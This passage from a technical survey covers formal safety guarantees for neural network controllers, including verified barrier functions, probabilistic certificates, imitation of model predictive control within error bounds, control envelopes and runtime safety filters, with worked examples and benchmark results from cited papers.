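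Training also has to prevent h from becoming negative everywhere, because the condition would then hold trivially for an empty safe set. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, train h to satisfy

min{ρ(x) − h(x), max over u of ḣ(x, u) + γh(x)} = 0,

where ρ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest forbidden state. At each permitted state, either h equals this distance or the barrier condition holds with nothing to spare. This pushes the safe set toward the largest possible one.

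After every 20 passes through the training data, a branch-and-bound verifier checks the conditions, and new training points come from the boxes it still cannot prove at the minimum size. On a pendulum with two state variables and a torque limit, this method produced a verified barrier with 36 hidden neurons in 20 minutes. A version that used an SMT solver ran for 89 minutes without a proof, taking 1.34 seconds to find each counterexample, compared with 0.004 seconds for branch-and-bound.

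The proof covers a controller that acts continuously. Wang and colleagues describe the gap to a digital controller as an open question.

Their verifier bounds h, its gradient and the plant's motion as separate ranges, although all three depend on the same state. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, keep more of this dependence. They compute straight-line bounds in x for each quantity, including the gradient. The condition multiplies the gradient by the motion, and a rule from 1976 handles such products. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

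ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right side contains no product of two unknowns, so linear bounds on the unknowns give a linear bound on their product. Where the bounds are too loose, the method splits the state space into smaller triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

Vertovec and colleagues verified two barriers, each with two layers of 64 neurons, in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal needed 11 and 30 minutes for the same networks. A barrier with 512 hidden neurons took 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time on it. Network size was not the main difficulty, since a barrier with two layers of 64 neurons on another benchmark took 36 minutes to verify and needed 3 million pieces. All the benchmarks, which include a cart and pole, were run on a desktop computer with an older graphics card.

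Few methods are this fast yet. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for neural control barriers still rely heavily on SMT solvers, and that most assume full knowledge of the plant.

### Reaching a goal safely

A reach-avoid certificate proves safety and arrival at a goal with one function V. In discrete time it needs three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β at every permitted start.
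- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state, with α greater than β.
- V falls by at least ε at each step from every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β.

V starts at or below β and keeps decreasing, so it never reaches α. It also has a lower bound, so it cannot decrease forever, and the state must eventually enter the goal.

The software tool Fossil automates the search for such certificates, using counterexample-guided training with an SMT solver as the verifier. *Formal Verification of Dynamical Models via Neural Synthesis* (Edwards, 2024) extends this approach from stability and safety to several combined properties, such as reaching a goal safely and then staying near it.

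Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, point out that checking every condition over the whole state space, as Fossil does, can take too much computation. Their case study is a spacecraft docking with another. The four state variables are its position and velocity in a plane, and two thrusters can each push with up to 1 newton in either direction. The speed limit is about 0.2 metres per second and rises slightly with distance from the other spacecraft. None of the reachability tools in ARCH-COMP could verify a similar docking task.

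Ordinary reinforcement learning produced controllers that almost always docked but often broke the safety rule. Controllers with two layers of 32, 64 and 200 neurons were each simulated 4,000 times, and were safe in 5, 100 and 92 per cent of runs respectively. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so proving safety directly would mean analysing about 50 copies of the network in sequence.

Verifying a certificate only requires checking one step ahead from each state. Mandal and colleagues trained a controller to bring a spacecraft into a square 0.7 metres wide around another craft. The controller had two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate had two layers of 30, and they used the program Marabou to check both. They ran five 12-hour trials for each of five starting regions, and the standard method succeeded in only one of the 25. They used their own version of the method with a different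 verifier from Fossil's, so the result doesn't measure Fossil's performance.

Two changes made the problem manageable by fixing V to a low constant in the goal and a high constant in the unsafe set, so that the condition on unsafe states holds by construction. All five trials then succeeded for starts within 2 metres in each direction, taking 1.9 hours on average, but only two of five succeeded for starts within 3 metres.

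To cover larger regions, they built a chain of controllers. The first covers a small region around the goal. Each later controller only has to bring the spacecraft from a larger region into the part that the previous certificate covers, and a switching rule then selects the previous controller. A chain of five covered all starting positions within 11 metres in each direction. Training and verification took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five trials at each stage.

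The proof therefore applies to five networks together with the switching rule, and the program on the spacecraft has to switch in the same way. The proof also gives no useful time limit for docking, because the required decrease in V is only 10⁻⁷ per step, so V could take ten million steps to fall by 1.

### Random disturbances

If random disturbances are unbounded, there may be no region where the system is certain to stay safe. Designers can instead require the barrier condition to hold with high probability at each step, but Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) warn in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that the risk can accumulate. If each step has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failure and there are 100 steps per second, the chance of at least one failure within ten seconds is 63 per cent.

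A supermartingale bounds the risk over the whole trajectory. It is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. To prove that the loop reaches the goal safely with probability at least ρ, one needs a function V, never negative, that satisfies

- V(x) ≤ 1 at every permitted start,
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state,
- E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) < 1/(1 − ρ).

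Let M = 1/(1 − ρ), and let p be the probability that V reaches M before the state enters the goal. If a run stops when either event happens, the expected value of V at that point is at least pM. It cannot exceed the starting value, which is at most 1, so p is at most 1/M = 1 − ρ. In the remaining runs V stays below M, and because V cannot keep falling on average without becoming negative, these runs reach the goal with probability 1. Abate traces the safety part of such proofs to maximal inequalities and the arrival part to convergence theorems for supermartingales.

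Suppose each step of the two-neuron loop also adds an independent random disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The permitted starts are |x| ≤ 0.3, the goal is |x| ≤ 0.1, and the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 0.9. The function V(x) = (x/0.3)² is at most 1 at the starts and at least 9 at the unsafe states. Between the goal and the unsafe states, the loop without the disturbance lowers x² by at least 0.0036 per step, while the disturbance raises the expected value of x² by 0.0025. V therefore falls on average, and the loop reaches the goal safely with probability at least 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

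If the disturbance is Gaussian, the true probability of staying safe is much higher than the proven bound, but proving a higher bound requires a steeper function. To prove 99.9999 per cent, V has to rise from at most 1 at the initial states to a million at the unsafe states.

### Learning and checking supermartingales

*VeRecycle* (2025) counts the learner-verifier framework of Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2023) among the leading ways to find such functions. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) describes a learner-verifier loop for stability. The learner and the verifier alternate as in the counterexample-guided training described above. If the method finds no proof within a time limit, it returns no controller.

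*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop for reach-avoid properties. Its verifier divides the state space into cells and computes an upper bound on the expected next value of V from each cell's centre. To do this, it divides the possible disturbances into cells and weights the highest value of V in each by that cell's probability. The bound must be lower than V at the centre by a margin that covers the rest of the state cell. This margin grows with the cell's size and with the Lipschitz constants (limits on how fast a function can change) of V, the controller and the plant, so a steep V needs very small cells.

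Badings and colleagues reduce the steepness by training the logarithm of V. To prove a probability of 99.9999 per cent, the logarithm only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. In one calculation for 99.99 per cent, this allowed cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension, which cuts the number of cells by a factor of at least 3,600 when there are two state variables. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants by giving each neuron its own weight and using the shape of the ReLU. In a small example, this lowered the constant from 10 to 4. With both changes, they consistently proved reach-avoid probabilities as high as 99.9999 per cent.

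### Barriers checked only on samples

Other researchers train barriers on large amounts of data and skip the proof, expecting more data to make violations rarer. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues compared several methods on their pendulum by testing the control barrier condition at a million grid points.

| Method | Computing time | Proof | Points that violate the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical safe set, coarse grid | 5 s | no | 1.9% |
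| Numerical safe set, finer grid | 104 s | no | 0.0064% |
| Neural barrier without verification | 585 s | no | 0.0013% |
| Neural barrier with SMT solver | 5,312 s | no | 0.77% |
| Neural barrier with branch-and-bound | 1,214 s | yes | 0% |

The unverified neural barrier failed at about 13 points in a million, so testing a few thousand random states would probably have revealed no violations. These violations invalidate the barrier as a proof, though they don't show that the pendulum would become unsafe.

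*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) explains that statistical methods guarantee with high confidence that the certificate conditions hold everywhere except in a small region, whose volume shrinks as the number of samples grows. A small region of violations can still affect many trajectories. Suppose a condition for the two-neuron loop fails only where |x| < 0.001. This region contains 0.1 per cent of the states between −1 and 1, but every trajectory that starts in that range eventually enters it. Sampling whole trajectories, as in the earlier test with 1,000 random starts, avoids this problem because it estimates the share of starts that fail.

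Sample checks can still be used on plants with too many state variables for a grid. Samples can also support a full proof if there is a known bound on how much the condition can change between them, as in the cell check of Badings and colleagues. But the samples must then cover the entire region at a fine enough spacing, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

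## Networks that inherit a guarantee from a controller already proved safe

For some plants, engineers already have a controller with a safety proof, or a rule that lists the safe actions in each state. A neural network can stand in for a controller that is too slow to run at every sampling step, or choose among the safe actions when the rule allows several. The network needs no certificate of its own if it provably stays close enough to the original controller or always follows the rule.

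### Copying an expert within an error bound

The expert is usually model predictive control. At each step, it searches for a plan of N actions with the lowest total cost

J = Σ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) + F(x_N), summed over k from 0 to N − 1,

where ℓ penalises distance from the target and control effort, and F penalises the final state. Every planned state and action must respect its limits, and the plan must end in a small terminal set around the target, where a simple backup controller provably works. The controller carries out only the first action, reads the new state and plans again. In a chemical reactor example by Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, this planning took 0.71 seconds on average, seven times as long as the sampling step.

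A trained network can output the first action directly. The difference e between its action and the expert's has the same effect as a disturbance added to the expert's command. If the expert keeps the loop safe under every such disturbance of size at most ε, and |e| never exceeds ε, the network keeps the loop safe too.

The two-neuron controller can serve as the expert in a small example. On |x| ≤ 0.9, its largest next state is 0.89. An error of ε in the action moves the next state by at most 0.1ε, so the interval stays forward invariant if

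0.89 + 0.1ε ≤ 0.9,

which means that a copy may err by at most 0.1. For an interval |x| ≤ r with r between 1/3 and 1, the same calculation gives ε ≤ 1 − r. On |x| ≤ 0.99 the copy may therefore err by only 0.01.

The bound has to hold at every state. Suppose a copy matches the expert everywhere except between 0.88 and 0.9, where its command is 0.2 too high. Its average error over the interval is about 0.002, far below the limit of 0.1. But from 0.9 the next state is 0.99 − 0.08 = 0.91, and every trajectory that starts in that range soon leaves the interval.

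### What copying does to cost

A copy can be safe and still perform worse than the expert. If the command in the two-neuron loop is always 0.1 too high, the state near the target follows x⁺ = 0.8x + 0.01 and settles at 0.05 instead of zero. The expert's squared states have a finite sum, but the copy's sum grows by about 0.0025 per step without limit. Hertneck and colleagues point out that switching to the backup controller inside the terminal set restores convergence, if ε is small enough for the state to reach that set.

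Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, work with the cost directly. Let V(x) be the lowest possible cost from state x, and suppose that ℓ is at least q|x|², with the target at zero. The network outputs a whole plan, which costs at most η|x|² + β more than the best one. After the first action, the rest of the plan plus one action of the backup controller is a valid plan for the next state, and it is cheaper by at least q|x|². Therefore

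V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − (q − η)|x|² + β.

If η is below q, V falls except near the target, where β can outweigh the decrease. If V also lies between a|x|² and b|x|², the state ends up within √(βb/(a(q − η))) of the target. If β = 0, the state converges to the target.

This argument requires the network's plan to respect all the limits, but a trained network's plan may break them. Wang, Margellos and Cannon therefore correct each plan by solving a series of convex optimisation problems, so the theorem applies to the corrected controller and not to the network alone. They also fit their upper bound on the plan's cost to sampled states, so the resulting bound on the excess cost holds, with a stated confidence, for most starting states. They caution that this "does not by itself establish" stability, because the theorem needs the bound to hold at every state in the region.

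### Building tolerance into the expert

An ordinary predictive controller may plan right up to its limits, where any error breaks them. Hertneck and colleagues make the expert robust by tightening the limits progressively along the plan, since errors have longer to build up by the later steps. For the reactor, which has two state variables, they allow an error of 0.0051 in a coolant command that ranges from 0 to 2. By the end of the 180-step plan, the limits on the state are about 27 per cent tighter.

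The error a network is allowed depends heavily on how the proof accounts for the growth of errors. Hertneck and colleagues use the fact that feedback can pull two nearby trajectories together, which slows the growth. An older method, which multiplies the error by a worst-case factor at each step, would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on the same reactor, and no trained network could meet that limit.

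To check the network, they drew random starting states, simulated each trajectory until it reached the terminal set, and compared the network with the expert at every step. In 99.87 per cent of 34,980 trajectories, the error stayed within the limit throughout. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true probability, subtracts

√(ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 34,980)) ≈ 0.0087.

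With 99 per cent confidence, the loop is stable and respects its limits from at least 99 per cent of starting states, which is a guarantee in the weakest of the three senses above. The same test found about 45 trajectories on which the network broke the error limit. Those trajectories may still have been safe, but the expert's proof does not cover them.

Sampling, training and checking took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The finished network needed 3 milliseconds per action, over 200 times faster than the expert, and its trajectories were almost indistinguishable from the expert's. From one starting state, a classical linear controller had more than three times the network's cost. However, the network imitates a cautious expert, whose tighter limits rule out some of the lowest-cost plans.

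Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, follow a similar procedure. They fix the largest allowed error in advance, tighten the limits to allow for it, then alternate between training and testing, adding data whenever the network fails the test. Their theorem guarantees stability if the error stays within the bound, but the test only estimates the probability that it does.

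### Proving the error bound from dense samples

A limit on how steeply the expert and the network can change makes it possible to bound the error between samples. If their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, and the network errs by at most ε₀ at each sample, then at a distance d from the nearest sample its error is at most

(L₁ + L₂)d + ε₀.

In the two-neuron example, both slopes are 3. With ε = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.01, every state must lie within 0.09/6 = 0.015 of a sample, so 60 samples cover |x| ≤ 0.9. The same spacing in four variables would take 60⁴ samples, or about 13 million.

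*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) applies this bound to a simulated reactor whose state is four concentrations. With an allowed error of 0.05, a tenth of the input range, the method needs 6.4 million samples. The largest error along 100 test trajectories was 0.0009, far below the allowed error. The network was about 35 times faster than the expert.

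Two gaps remain in this proof. Alsmeier and colleagues estimate the slope of the expert's rule from 10,000 points, so the rule may be steeper between them. The rule can also change abruptly where a different limit starts to constrain the plan. The theorem therefore assumes that each state has a nearby sample within the same smooth piece of the rule, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense sampling alone does not ensure this. The problem is easier for linear plants because the expert's rule is typically piecewise linear. Wang, Margellos and Cannon describe earlier work that computes the worst error exactly in this case by mixed-integer programming.

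Tolerating error also shrinks the operating region. In a second example, a drone that moves vertically, Alsmeier and colleagues allow a thrust error of 3 newtons in a range of 60 newtons. By the last tightened step of a 30-step plan, this allowance removes 31 per cent of the permitted height range and 37 per cent of the speed range, and a longer plan would remove more.

### Dividing the plant into cells

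If designers know which actions are safe, their network does not have to imitate a particular controller. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) compute the safe actions from a finite abstraction, which replaces the continuous plant with a graph of cells. They use the fact that a ReLU network follows the rule u = Kx + b, with fixed K and b, on each of its linear regions.

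1. Divide the state space into cells, and the possible values of K and b into boxes.
2. For each cell and box, use a reachability tool to enclose all states that the plant can reach in one step. Draw an arrow to every cell that this set touches.
3. Mark the obstacles as unsafe. Then mark any cell from which every box can lead to an unsafe cell, and repeat until no new cell qualifies.
4. For each remaining cell, list the boxes whose arrows all lead to other remaining cells.

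A controller that uses only listed boxes can never leave the remaining cells, so it is safe for unlimited time.

For the two-neuron plant, a simplified version sorts commands into groups 0.1 wide and states into cells 0.3 wide. From the cell between 0.6 and 0.9, commands between −1 and −0.9 lead to a state of at most 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.9, so they are safe. Commands between −0.9 and −0.8 can lead to 0.91, so they are not safe as a group. From the cell between 0.3 and 0.6, every command is safe because a command of +1 leads to at most 0.76.

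Sun and Shoukry train a small network for each remaining cell, then project its weights so that every K and b it uses in that cell falls in a listed box. The projection is a linear program that keeps the change in the network's actions small. It changes only the output layer, because the hidden layers determine where the linear regions lie. A fixed set of additional neurons selects the network for the current cell.

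The method was tested on a simulated wheeled robot with three state variables, using 552 cells and networks with four hidden neurons each. The projected networks steered the robot clear of obstacles from starting states where it crashed under ordinary imitation networks, which were trained on the same data and had up to three layers of 128 neurons.

The construction guarantees safety but not that the system will reach its goal, because an arrow means only that some states in a cell may reach the next one. Sun and Shoukry write that their method removes the need for formal verification after training, but they explain that guaranteeing the system reaches the goal takes an extra verification step. If one of the small networks fails that step, they can retrain it without changing the others.

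### The number of cells

Sun and Shoukry measured how the computation grows on a simple linear plant with two inputs.

| State variables | Cells | Time for reachable sets | Time to build the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 4 | 276 | 2.7 s | 2.6 s |
| 6 | 1,104 | 12 s | 34 s |
| 8 | 4,416 | 57 s | 8.7 min |
| 10 | 17,664 | 4.3 min | 2.7 h |

The number of cells doubles with each added variable, as it would if each new variable were cut into only two intervals, and a finer division would make it grow faster. The rules also have to be divided. With ten state variables and two inputs, K and b together contain 22 numbers, but the number of boxes stayed fixed in this test.

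Using a neural network to narrow the search can reduce the work. In *NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021), a trained network outputs an action at the centre of each cell, and the program considers only that action and a few close to it. Dynamic programming then picks the actions with the highest probability of meeting the specification within H steps. If that probability is too low, the program trains a new network on the resulting table, trains it further and uses it to guide another search. This method was more than 50 times faster than existing tools on some high-dimensional systems, and in some cases more than 100 times faster.

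The final controller in *NNSynth* is the table, not the network. Its probability of success on the real-valued plant can differ from the one computed on the cells by up to

λ · H · A · L,

where λ is the cell size, A is the volume of the state space and L limits how fast the transition probabilities change with the state. Halving λ halves this error but multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ for n state variables. The guaranteed probability is also an average over starting cells, so the controller may do much worse from some of them.

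### Staying inside a proved envelope

A control envelope lists all actions proved safe in each state, and it can do so with formulas instead of cells. For the two-neuron plant on |x| ≤ 0.9, the envelope contains every available action with

|1.1x + 0.1u| ≤ 0.9.

This allows only commands from −1 to −0.9 at x = 0.9, but any command at x = 0.5. A network that outputs +1 at x = 0.5 would fail the copying test, because the expert outputs −1, but it would satisfy the envelope, because the next state is only 0.65. However, like a barrier function, the envelope does not require progress toward the target.

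Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduce a method called VerSAILLE that starts from such an envelope. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about programs that interact with continuous motion. Their main example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The safety claim has the form

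accInit → [(control; motion)*] gap > 0.

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that the statement after them holds after every possible run. The formula therefore means that, from any permitted start, the cars never collide, however long the trip lasts. A theorem prover checks this using an invariant, accInv, which holds at the start, still holds after each round of control and motion, and rules out a collision.

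A simple invariant for two cars is that the gap between them must always exceed the distance the rear car needs to slow to the front car's speed. Suppose the rear car is closing at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. If the gap is 15 metres and the controller acts once per second, coasting is unsafe because the gap would shrink to 5 metres while the car still needed 10. Braking at 2.2 metres per second squared or harder preserves the invariant. The envelope contains all these braking levels, and a network can choose among them for comfort or fuel use.

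A tool called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula, accCtrlFml, that relates the current state to the chosen action. The remaining task is to prove that the network's output satisfies

accInv → accCtrlFml

for every input. In other words, whenever the invariant holds, the network's action lies inside the envelope. Teuber and colleagues prove that this implication transfers the safety theorem from the envelope to the loop with the network. The verifier has to analyse only one evaluation of the network, with no simulation of the car's motion, since the proof of the envelope already covers the motion for unlimited time. After retraining, only this check has to run again.

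The check is harder than most verification problems for networks, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed and most fast verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curved conditions between straight pieces and pass the linear problems to an existing verifier. If it reports a counterexample, they test the original condition exactly on the surrounding region where the ReLU network is linear. This removes false alarms and yields a complete list of the regions where the network leaves the envelope.

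For the cruise control networks, the program either proved safety or listed all such regions in 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network's size and how finely the program approximated the curves. Reachability tools could not prove the same property, because their overestimates make safe actions near the edge of the invariant appear to take the system outside it.

The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU neurons. The proof depends on every assumption of the envelope, including a constant speed for the front car and exact arithmetic, which a running program only approximates. They also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It did very well in tests, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. The method also found unsafe advice in networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions.

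## Filters that correct the network's actions during operation

A control envelope makes a network safe only if the network stays inside it at every state, and training often fails to achieve that. A safety filter enforces the envelope while the plant is running. At each step, the filter checks the network's proposed action against a safety constraint and, if the action violates it, substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it. Other actions pass through unchanged.

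### The nearest safe action

For the two-neuron plant with safe set |x| ≤ 0.9, the filter solves

minimise (u − v)² subject to |1.1x + 0.1u| ≤ 0.9 and |u| ≤ 1,

where v is the network's proposal. Suppose a badly trained network always proposes 0. At x = 0.5 the next state would be 0.55, so the filter does nothing. At x = 0.9 the next state would be 0.99. The constraint requires u ≤ −0.9, so the filter applies −0.9 and the state stays at 0.9.

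This constraint is the same as h(x⁺) ≥ 0 for the barrier function h(x) = 0.9 − |x|. A stricter filter uses the full barrier condition, h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)h(x). With α = 0.2, the state may cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance to the boundary in one step. From x = 0.5, it may go no further than 0.58, which limits u to 0.3.

Most work on filters uses continuous time. For a plant with ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the program in Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), *Control Barrier Functions*, is, in its simplest form,

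minimise ½|u − v|² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x).

The left side of the constraint is the rate of change of h. At a given state it is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve quickly. For cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv_f, where D is the gap to the car ahead, v_f is the speed of the following car and τ is the shortest permitted time gap. They ran such a filter on small wheeled robots that followed one another in a lane. An earlier paper, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames and Xu, 2016), applied the approach to cruise control and lane keeping.

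With one constraint, written a·u ≥ b, and no actuator limits, the program has an exact solution:

u = v + ReLU(b − a·v) a/|a|².

### States where the filter has no solution

If a disturbance pushes the two-neuron plant from 0.9 to 0.95, the constraint requires 1.045 + 0.1u ≤ 0.9, or u ≤ −1.45. The actuator can go no lower than −1, so the filter has no solution here or at any other state above 0.909. The software still has to send some command. A constant −1 would bring the state back within 0.9 in eight steps. If the software sent 0 instead, the next state would be 1.045, from which the plant cannot recover.

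A gentler barrier condition can help. With α = 0.1 and a current state of 0.95, the next state only has to be at most 0.945, which u = −1 achieves exactly. Ames and colleagues point out that applying the condition outside the safe set drives the state back after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. The actuator must still be strong enough, and at 0.99 even the gentler condition has no solution.

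The basic quadratic program above leaves out actuator limits. To include them, Ames and colleagues shrink the safe set using a backup manoeuvre, such as braking hard. Given a function ρ(x) that is positive at permitted states, they define h(x) as the lowest value of ρ along the trajectory that the backup manoeuvre produces from x. For the two-neuron plant with ρ(x) = 1.2 − |x| and a backup that pushes toward zero with full force, the safe set is |x| ≤ 1, the largest that the actuator allows. The filter has a solution everywhere in this set because the backup action always satisfies the constraint. For most plants, computing h and its gradient requires simulation, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

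When a barrier h depends only on a robot's position, the action does not appear in its rate of change, ḣ, because a motor changes the robot's acceleration. If the robot reaches the boundary at speed, no action can stop it at once. Ames and colleagues therefore constrain the second derivative, ḧ ≥ −a₁h − a₂ḣ, which makes the robot slow down earlier. The constants a₁ and a₂ have to suit the starting position and speed.

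In *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, Hu, Lan and Liu (2024) model the plant with a neural network. They call a filter persistently feasible if a suitable action exists at every state. They search offline for a smaller safe set and test it on sampled states, with a margin that covers the states in between.

### Projection as the network's last layer

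A network trained without a filter has not learned to account for the filter's corrections. In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) make the correction part of the network and backpropagate through it during training.

The method starts with a linear controller u = Kx and a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, both obtained from a matrix inequality. Under this controller, V falls at a chosen rate for every disturbance within a given bound. At each state, the actions that achieve this decrease form a convex set, and the last layer moves the network's output to the nearest point of that set. The set is never empty because it contains Kx. If the bound on the disturbance does not depend on the action, the projection is a single ReLU operation like the formula above. Otherwise the layer solves a small optimisation problem. Gradients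 pass through the projection, so training improves the action that the plant receives.

The table gives average costs for networks trained by the same reinforcement learning method with and without the projection. The adversarial disturbance stays within the bound but is optimised to raise the cost.

| Plant | Disturbance | Network alone | Robust linear controller | Network with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
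| Cart and pole | ordinary | 7.2 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Cart and pole | adversarial | 172 | 42 | 16 |
| Quadrotor | ordinary | 7.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| Quadrotor | adversarial | 138 | 65 | 27 |
| Small power grid | ordinary | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Small power grid | adversarial | unstable | 0.99 | 8.91 |

The projected network has a lower cost than the linear controller under ordinary conditions and stays stable under the adversarial disturbance. On the power grid, however, its cost under that disturbance is nine times the linear controller's. The proof guarantees that V falls but does not establish which controller has the lower cost.

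The projection adds little computation when it is a single ReLU operation, as in the quadrotor test, where 50 parallel runs took 1.30 seconds instead of 1.19. On the cart and pole, where the projection requires solving an optimisation problem, the time rose from 0.84 to 13.4 seconds. The set of stabilising actions does not account for actuator limits, and the proof assumes that the action is updated continuously. Donti and colleagues used trial and error to choose time steps short enough to approximate continuous updates.

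### Switching to a verified backup controller

A shield predicts the next state under the network's proposed action. If that state lies in a set that a backup controller provably never leaves, the shield applies the proposed action. Otherwise it applies the backup controller's action, which need not be the nearest safe one. With u = clamp(−3x, −1, 1) as the backup for the two-neuron plant, the shield replaces a proposal of 0 at x = 0.9 with −1, although −0.9 would have been enough. But a shield always has an action available inside its set.

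Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, extract the backup from the network itself:

1. Fit a linear rule to the network's actions along simulated trajectories, with a large penalty for unsafe states.
2. Use sum-of-squares programming to search for a polynomial barrier that proves the rule safe.
3. If the search fails, halve the size of the set of starting states and try again.
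4. Once a proof succeeds, pick a starting state that it does not cover and repeat, until the proved sets together cover all starts.

The result is a short program that selects a linear rule according to the current state. For a pendulum that must stay within 23 degrees of upright, the program has three rules.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 plants in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The shield prevented every violation. On seven plants, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows some of the other eight.

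| Plant | State variables | Failures without shield | Interventions in 5 million steps | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 10% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 6% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 5% |
| Line of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6% |
| Oscillator with signal filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21% |

Even on the oscillator, the shield changed fewer than 2 per cent of actions. About a quarter of those interventions did not prevent an unsafe decision. With the eight cars, the network often proposed another unsafe action straight after a correction, so the shield had to intervene several times in a row.

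The shielded networks reached a steady state faster than the extracted programs did alone, taking about a third of the time on the cart and pole. This shows the benefit of keeping the network. The comparison leaves out the unshielded network, so it doesn't measure how much the shield reduces performance.

A more detailed barrier permits more states but takes longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions by 4 per cent but increased the added running time from 7 to 27 per cent. For the eight cars, the search at degree 8 found no barrier within two hours.

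A shield can also be replaced without retraining the network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, the original network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. They built a new shield in under ten minutes, and it prevented all the failures with about nine interventions per run.

### Verified linear controllers for larger plants

Extracting the backup controller from the network gets harder when the network is trained for more than safety. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) fitted 50 linear rules to a network trained only to keep a pendulum safe, and could verify 35 of them. When the reward also required the pendulum to keep moving, they could verify none.

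They therefore build the backup before training. They generate ten linear controllers by classical methods and search for a schedule that switches between them every 100 steps. For linear plants with bounded noise, they compute the reachable set at each step and accept a schedule if none of these sets contains an unsafe state. They then train the network with the shield in place.

Training with the shield produced no safety violations, whereas unshielded training produced between 3 and 3.6 million per benchmark. The final reward was higher with the shield on 19 of 24 benchmarks. On others it was lower, by 40 per cent in the worst cases. The proofs cover 500 or 1,000 steps, unless a later reachable set fits inside an earlier one.

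The largest verified plant had 896 state variables and took 49 minutes on average. It consists of 32 slightly different copies of a 28-variable helicopter model that do not affect one another, and Xiong and Jagannathan acknowledge that they could have verified each copy separately. The result is therefore weaker evidence about plants whose variables all interact.

### What still has to be proved

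With a filter, safety no longer depends on what the network proposes, so the network can be any size and engineers can retrain it freely. The proof must instead cover the filter's barrier or backup controller, the model that predicts the next state, the existence of a solution at every state the plant can reach, and the filter's computation time. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, prove safety for a model that approximates the plant's motion in steps of 0.01 seconds, and the model's errors carry over to the shield.

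A filter has to compute its correction quickly because a late one can be useless. If the two-neuron plant is at 0.9 and the previous command of 0 continues for one extra step, the state reaches 0.99. Full force then takes 25 steps to bring it back within 0.9. Hu and colleagues reduced computing time by replacing each ReLU in their plant model with polynomial bounds. This made their controller 10 to 100 times faster than one that represents the model exactly by mixed-integer programming.

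Many filters on robots relax the constraint by an amount s, called slack, and add a penalty on s to the objective, so that the program always has a solution. That solution may be unsafe even where a safe action exists. In the two-neuron example at x = 0.9, with a proposal of 0 and a penalty of 100s², the filter chooses −0.45 instead of −0.9. The next state is 0.945, and if the network keeps proposing 0, the state climbs toward 1.

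*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses such slack with a learned barrier. Its evidence that the barrier condition holds is the behaviour of the closed loop, not an analytical proof. In the hardware study, the barrier also depends on what the robot observes, which adds assumptions about perception. Other researchers aim for learned filters that can be verified. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its filters on three small plants: a double integrator, a system of four water tanks, and a cart and pole.

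### Performance with the filter in place

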